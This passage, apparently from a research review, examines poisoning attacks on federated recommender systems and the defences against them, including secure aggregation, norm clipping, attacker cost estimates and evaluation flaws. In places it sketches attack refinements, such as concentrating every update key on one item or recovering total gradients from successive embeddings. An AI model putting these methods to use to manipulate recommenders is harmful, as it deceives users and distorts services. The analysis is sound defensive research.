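| Yelp (sample) | 93,386 | 47.81 MB | 0.52 MB |

Every client sends the same number of keys, 300 for MovieLens-1M and 500 for Yelp, so the servers cannot count a user's items. Users with fewer items add empty updates, and users with more leave some out at random. The fixed number also limits attackers. In an attack on the whole catalogue, such as ClusterAttack, each account could alter only 300 films per round.

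It does much less against a targeted attack. Mai and colleagues limit the size of the values that a client can send, but only to keep the total from overflowing. The servers cannot see which items the keys select, and nothing in the protocol appears to stop a fake account from pointing all 500 keys at the same item. That account could then move the item 500 times as far as a single update of the maximum allowed size.

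Mai and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Kvsagg, for revealing how many clients rated each item in a batch. A server needs that count to average the updates for each item, so even the most basic step towards handling sparse updates properly gives up some privacy.

*SARA* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) has a similar aim and combines lightweight cryptography with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person. It hides users' gradients, as well as which items they rated and how many. Clients send up to 98.28% fewer item gradients than they would if they sent one for every item in the catalogue.

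Zheng and colleagues present SARA as a privacy service, and in their summary they mention no way to filter malicious updates. Because SARA hides the gradients and the number of rated items, the server can't use filters that compare clients' uploads or count the items in them. SARA would need a check that works on hidden data.

### Checking updates that the server cannot read

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince a server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each client encrypts its update and proves that neither the whole update nor any number in it is too large. The server drops clients whose proofs fail, and a small committee of clients helps it decrypt the total of the remaining updates. Malicious clients can still send any update within these limits.

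Earlier systems were less practical than Armadillo. In RoFL, the server has to abandon the round when it detects cheating. In EIFFeL, each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. ACORN-robust takes 9 to 13 message exchanges for 1,000 clients, compared with three for Armadillo.

This is effectively norm clipping that the server can enforce without seeing the updates. It should therefore protect a recommender no better than ordinary clipping, which failed against Spattack on the Steam dataset when only 1% of clients were malicious.

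Armadillo could even do worse, because a limit on the whole upload is looser than a limit on each item. An average Steam client updates about 61 games. If those gradients are equally long, the whole upload is about eight times as long as each one. A limit that accepts this upload would also let a fake account send a gradient about eight times as long as an honest client's for a single game. Armadillo also limits the individual numbers in an upload, and setting that limit tightly would narrow the gap.

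Large item tables are another obstacle. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and tested it with up to about 16,000 numbers per client. The MovieLens-100K item table has about 54,000 numbers when each embedding has 32, and the Yelp table above has about six million. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients scale their updates to a standard length and send a separate cryptographic commitment for every number. The accompanying proofs stay small, but the commitments, at a typical 32 bytes each, would take up about 190 MB per client per round for the Yelp table.

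Some researchers go further and apply a robust aggregation rule to hidden updates. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), clients split their updates into secret shares and jointly calculate the result. Checking the updates' length uses up precomputed random values, and larger models need more of them. *VFEFL* (2025) instead compares each client's encrypted model with a baseline that the server trains on a small clean dataset. A recommender company might collect such data from paid volunteers, but a small group would have used few obscure items, so the baseline would give little guidance on how those items' embeddings should change.

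Trusted hardware is the most flexible option. The server decrypts updates only inside a protected part of its processor, where it can run the median, UNION or any other check without showing the updates to its operator. The operator may still see which parts of memory the program accesses, and with sparse updates this could reveal which items a client sent updates for. *OLIVE* (2022) addresses this risk with "oblivious" methods, whose memory accesses do not depend on the data, but these require extra computation. Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware.

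A few defences designed for recommenders avoid the conflict because they do not need individual users' updates. One limits how far each item's embedding can move per round, which requires only the combined update. PIECK's defence runs on users' devices.

### Does hiding gradients weaken the attacker?

Secure aggregation also hides honest gradients from attackers, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that this does not protect the model, because malicious clients can do great damage by sending random noise. But when they tested this attack against defences, they gave the attackers 5%, 10% or 15% of clients, compared with 1%, 3% or 5% for attackers who could see honest gradients. The table compares the loss in HR@5 at 5%, the only share used in both sets of tests.

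| Dataset | Median: opposite gradients | Median: noise | Norm clipping: opposite gradients | Norm clipping: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 85% | 15% | 78% | None |
| MovieLens-1M | 85% | 96% | 53% | 8% |
| Steam | 90% | 90% | 87% | 97% |

Their conclusion fits Steam, where noise did at least as much damage as opposite gradients under both rules. It is too strong for norm clipping on the MovieLens datasets, where attackers who could not see honest gradients did little harm. Clipping is also the easiest rule to combine with secure aggregation, so the two might work well together on dense data.

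However, secure aggregation hides only individual gradients, not their total. Participants receive the new item embeddings each round, so an attacker with accounts in consecutive rounds can subtract the old embeddings from the new ones and divide by the learning rate to recover the total gradient. The attacker could then send the opposite of the previous round's total. If honest gradients change slowly, this might do nearly as much damage as the version of Spattack that sees every honest gradient, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

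## How well do these experiments represent a real service?

An attacker who controls 0.1% of the clients has six accounts on MovieLens-1M, but would need 10,000 in a service with ten million clients. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could run that many, and the answer depends on whether the attacker wants to ruin the whole model or promote a single item.

| Malicious share | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Service with ten million clients |
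|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 9 | 61 | 37 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 49 | 317 | 197 | 500,000 |
| 15% | 166 | 1,066 | 662 | 1,500,000 |

In the Spattack tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, every client took part in every round, the attack usually began in the first round, and some attackers saw every honest client's gradients. The researchers present this as a worst case and acknowledge that full knowledge of all users is hard to get.

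Some promotion attacks rest on much weaker assumptions. PoisonFRS, from Yin, Xu and colleagues, uses only the item embeddings that the server sends to participants. It also does not need to start early. The attack normally began at round 50 of 300, but on Yelp it worked better when it began at round 150 or 200, when the embeddings showed more clearly which items were popular.

### The case against large attacks

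Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most research on poisoning federated learning assumes attackers who could not exist in practice. Some attacks require control of up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's Gboard keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only alter training data, and about 0.01% for attackers who write their own updates, because they must break into each device and keep control of it.

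The argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the target app. People with such skills and access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

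Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments on two image datasets and one dataset of shopping records. They used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server selected 25 to 50 of them per round. When 1% of clients were malicious, robust aggregation rules kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. Norm clipping did as well as rules that need more computation.

They even found the plain mean "highly robust" at realistic shares of malicious clients, because most rounds include none. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients are selected per round, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client.

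This last finding is weaker than it seems. Shejwalkar and colleagues score each model by the highest accuracy it reaches in any round, and they note that a single malicious client stops a model that uses a plain mean from learning any further. A model could therefore score well only because it trained for a long time before the server first selected an attacker. A live service keeps training, and large ones may select as many as 5,000 clients per round. With that many clients, about 40% of rounds would include a malicious one even if only 0.01% of all clients were malicious. The paper also gives two different figures for the damage to a handwriting model at that share, ten percentage points in the introduction and about two in the results.

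### How later work replied

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out fake accounts. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an attacker can easily register new accounts on a shopping site.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, trace much of the disagreement to this difference. They agree that attackers can't flood Gboard or Siri with fake clients, but think apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

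The cost estimates use assumed prices, not market data, and also assume that one in a hundred hijacked devices has the target app. At $1 per device, an attacker who needs 100 real users' devices must buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100.

They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes data from a few compromised real devices and uses it to generate training data for many fake clients. With 20% of clients malicious and median aggregation, an image classifier's accuracy was 33% when all the malicious clients were fake, which would cost the attacker $251, and 11% when all were compromised, which would cost $20,000. Using one compromised client and 249 fake ones would cost $250 and reduced accuracy to 13%. Random guessing would score 10%.

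At $1 per account, attacks on small services look cheap, but controlling 20% of the clients on a service with ten million would cost $2 million, and the attacker would have to keep two million accounts running unnoticed.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept much of the 2021 argument, including that coordinating hundreds of thousands of devices is impractical. They also warn that identity checks may catch fake clients. They instead propose malware that poisons each infected phone's updates without contacting the other phones, and report that it got past eight defences on classification tasks.

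An attacker promoting an item would need even less coordination, because the malware could include the item's name and each copy could compute a suitable update from the embeddings it receives.

### When the attacker needs only one item

All three papers studied attempts to ruin a whole classifier. If an attacker instead wants to outnumber honest clients on one unpopular item, the size of the catalogue matters as much as the number of users.

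Suppose a service has ten million honest users with 100 items each, and each client draws one negative sample per positive. If the catalogue has 10,000 films, about 100,000 honest clients will draw each unwatched film. To outnumber those honest clients, an attacker needs about 1% of all clients, far above the limits proposed by Shejwalkar and colleagues. If the catalogue has ten million products, only about 100 honest clients will draw each unused product. An attacker would then need just over 100 accounts, or about 0.001% of clients, a tenth of the stricter limit.

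Catalogues of that size exist. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) puts the number of items in real services "easily in the order of tens of millions". At $25 per phone, the attacker would spend about $2,500 to outnumber honest clients on one product in the large catalogue, compared with $2.5 million for a film in the small one. The cost of phones therefore protects a film service much better than a large marketplace.

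Selecting only some clients per round would slow the attack on the marketplace. If the server selected 5,000 clients at a time, the attacker's 100 accounts would send an update about once every 20 rounds. But honest updates for the product would be equally rare, so honest clients would have little chance to repair the damage.

PoisonFRS provides the best evidence that very small attacks can work. On MovieLens-20M, which has 138,493 users, about 42 fake accounts (0.03% of users) put the least-rated film in the top five for 99% of real users. On Steam, where 0.03% is a single account, the promoted game reached 98% of users. The results were the same whether the server aggregated updates with the mean or the median.

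These results are hard to reconcile with the number of honest updates. If every client took part, about 750 honest clients would draw an unwatched MovieLens-20M film as a negative, so 42 fake accounts should not control the median. One possible explanation is that the server selected so few clients per round that a fake account was the only client, or one of two, to update the target. Yin, Xu and colleagues do not list the number selected among their settings.

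The test of norm clipping may also have been too easy on the attacker. It used a limit of 3 and a learning rate of 0.05. With the pairwise loss in these experiments, one training pair can change an item's embedding by at most 0.05 times the length of the user's embedding. If that length is about 1, the limit is 60 times what an honest client needs for that item. A tighter limit might have stopped the attack or at least slowed it.

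### Checks on accounts

A company can also make fake accounts harder to use by checking for tampered devices before it examines any updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention Android's SafetyNet, which helps apps do this. If such a check worked perfectly, an attacker could not write a false update directly but could still invent a viewing history.

Comparisons by Yin, Xu and colleagues suggest that this would make a large difference. They also tested an attack in which fake accounts trained normally on invented histories that included a few popular items. On Yelp, with no defence, this attack reached no users when 1% of accounts were fake and 43% of users when 5% (more than 700 accounts) were fake. PoisonFRS reached 72% of users with about four fake accounts.

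Yin, Xu and colleagues argue that fake users are cheap because one device can impersonate many of them. Limiting each verified phone to one training account would remove much of that saving. A company could also make new accounts wait several weeks before their updates count, or limit how often each account takes part. These measures would delay learning from genuine new users, and device checks could shut out people with old or modified phones.

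Neither Zhang, Zhang and colleagues nor Yin, Xu and colleagues tested account security controls. In their simulations, fake accounts join without any checks and stay until training ends. The results therefore show what an attacker can do after getting past a company's account security, but not how many fake accounts would get past it.

### What the accuracy scores can hide

Many of the accuracy figures come from ranking one hidden item against 100 random ones. If the hidden item is in position R in the full catalogue of N items, its chance of reaching the top K against S random items is

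Σ_{i=0}^{K−1} C(R−1, i) · C(N−R, S−i) / C(N−1, S)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, use this kind of calculation to show how forgiving the test is. An item in position 1,490 out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 against 100 random items. By the same calculation, a Steam game in about position 500 out of 5,134 counts as a top-ten hit half the time, although no user would scroll that far.

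*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) found that this shortcut can reverse which of two recommenders looks better, even when results are averaged over many samples. Researchers have since proposed corrections, but *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* reports that major gaps remain.

Sampling can overstate the hit ratio (HR@10) but can't understate it, apart from chance variation in training. An item in the true top ten has at most nine items above it, so it also ranks in the top ten of any random sample that includes it. When Spattack reduces the sampled HR@10 on Steam to 0.03, the true value is at most 0.03, so the collapse is not an artifact of sampling.

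Results that show little harm are less reliable. The two tests of ClusterAttack suggested that an attack may scramble the top of users' lists while barely changing the sampled score. Defences that appear to reduce accuracy only slightly on MovieLens could also be disrupting the top of the lists.

Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. In the MovieLens-100K tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, HR@5 was slightly higher under FedAttack than without an attack, but the difference amounts to three or four people. Their tables give no ranges, and Yin, Xu and colleagues do not mention repeated runs either. Mozaffari and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and reported the median and the spread.

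When a study hides each user's latest choice to test a model, the model can still learn from choices that other users made later. Hidasi and Czapp found that this makes the test easier than making recommendations in a live service, where those later choices don't exist yet. Studies that convert film ratings to yes or no can also count a one-star rating as a sign that someone liked the film.

Experiments with attacks on recommenders that use the order of a user's choices have a more specific problem. In MovieLens-10M, 27% of the ratings have the same timestamp as another rating by the same user. The file lists films by ID number, so two people who rated the same films in different orders can appear to have rated them in the same order. Hidasi and Czapp conclude that the patterns a model finds there are artificial. They did not test MovieLens-1M, the dataset used in DARTS, but the same check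 would show whether the DARTS attack depended on such patterns.

### Services and users that respond

In these simulations, users never react to what the model recommends. On a real service, people might click on a promoted game, which would give it genuine players and help it spread. They might also ignore it or complain. An exposure ratio doesn't measure whether anyone would buy the item.

The choice of target also affects how realistic the experiments are. Yin, Xu and colleagues always promoted the item with the fewest ratings. This is a reasonable stand-in for a new seller's product, but a company would probably notice if a film with almost no viewers suddenly appeared in everyone's top five. A more cautious attacker might promote a moderately popular item to fewer people. That would be harder to spot, but the item would also receive more honest updates.

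There is little public evidence from working systems to compare with the simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues name three production systems, none of which is a recommender. They are Gboard's word prediction, Siri's speech recognition and a credit-risk model at the Chinese bank WeBank. The researchers report that the plain mean was the only aggregation rule in practical use, and Mozaffari and colleagues repeated that claim in 2024. Mi and colleagues, who reviewed research on federated recommenders up to early 2025, write that too little work on practical scenarios is "severely limiting" the deployment of these recommenders.

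Real events suggest that attackers could have the motive and the means. Yan and colleagues point to sellers of dietary supplements who target older people, and to Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook to aim political messages at swing voters. Mouri and colleagues cite Triada and Joker, two families of phone malware. The first two cases involved targeted marketing and the others ordinary malware, so none shows that anyone has poisoned a federated recommender.
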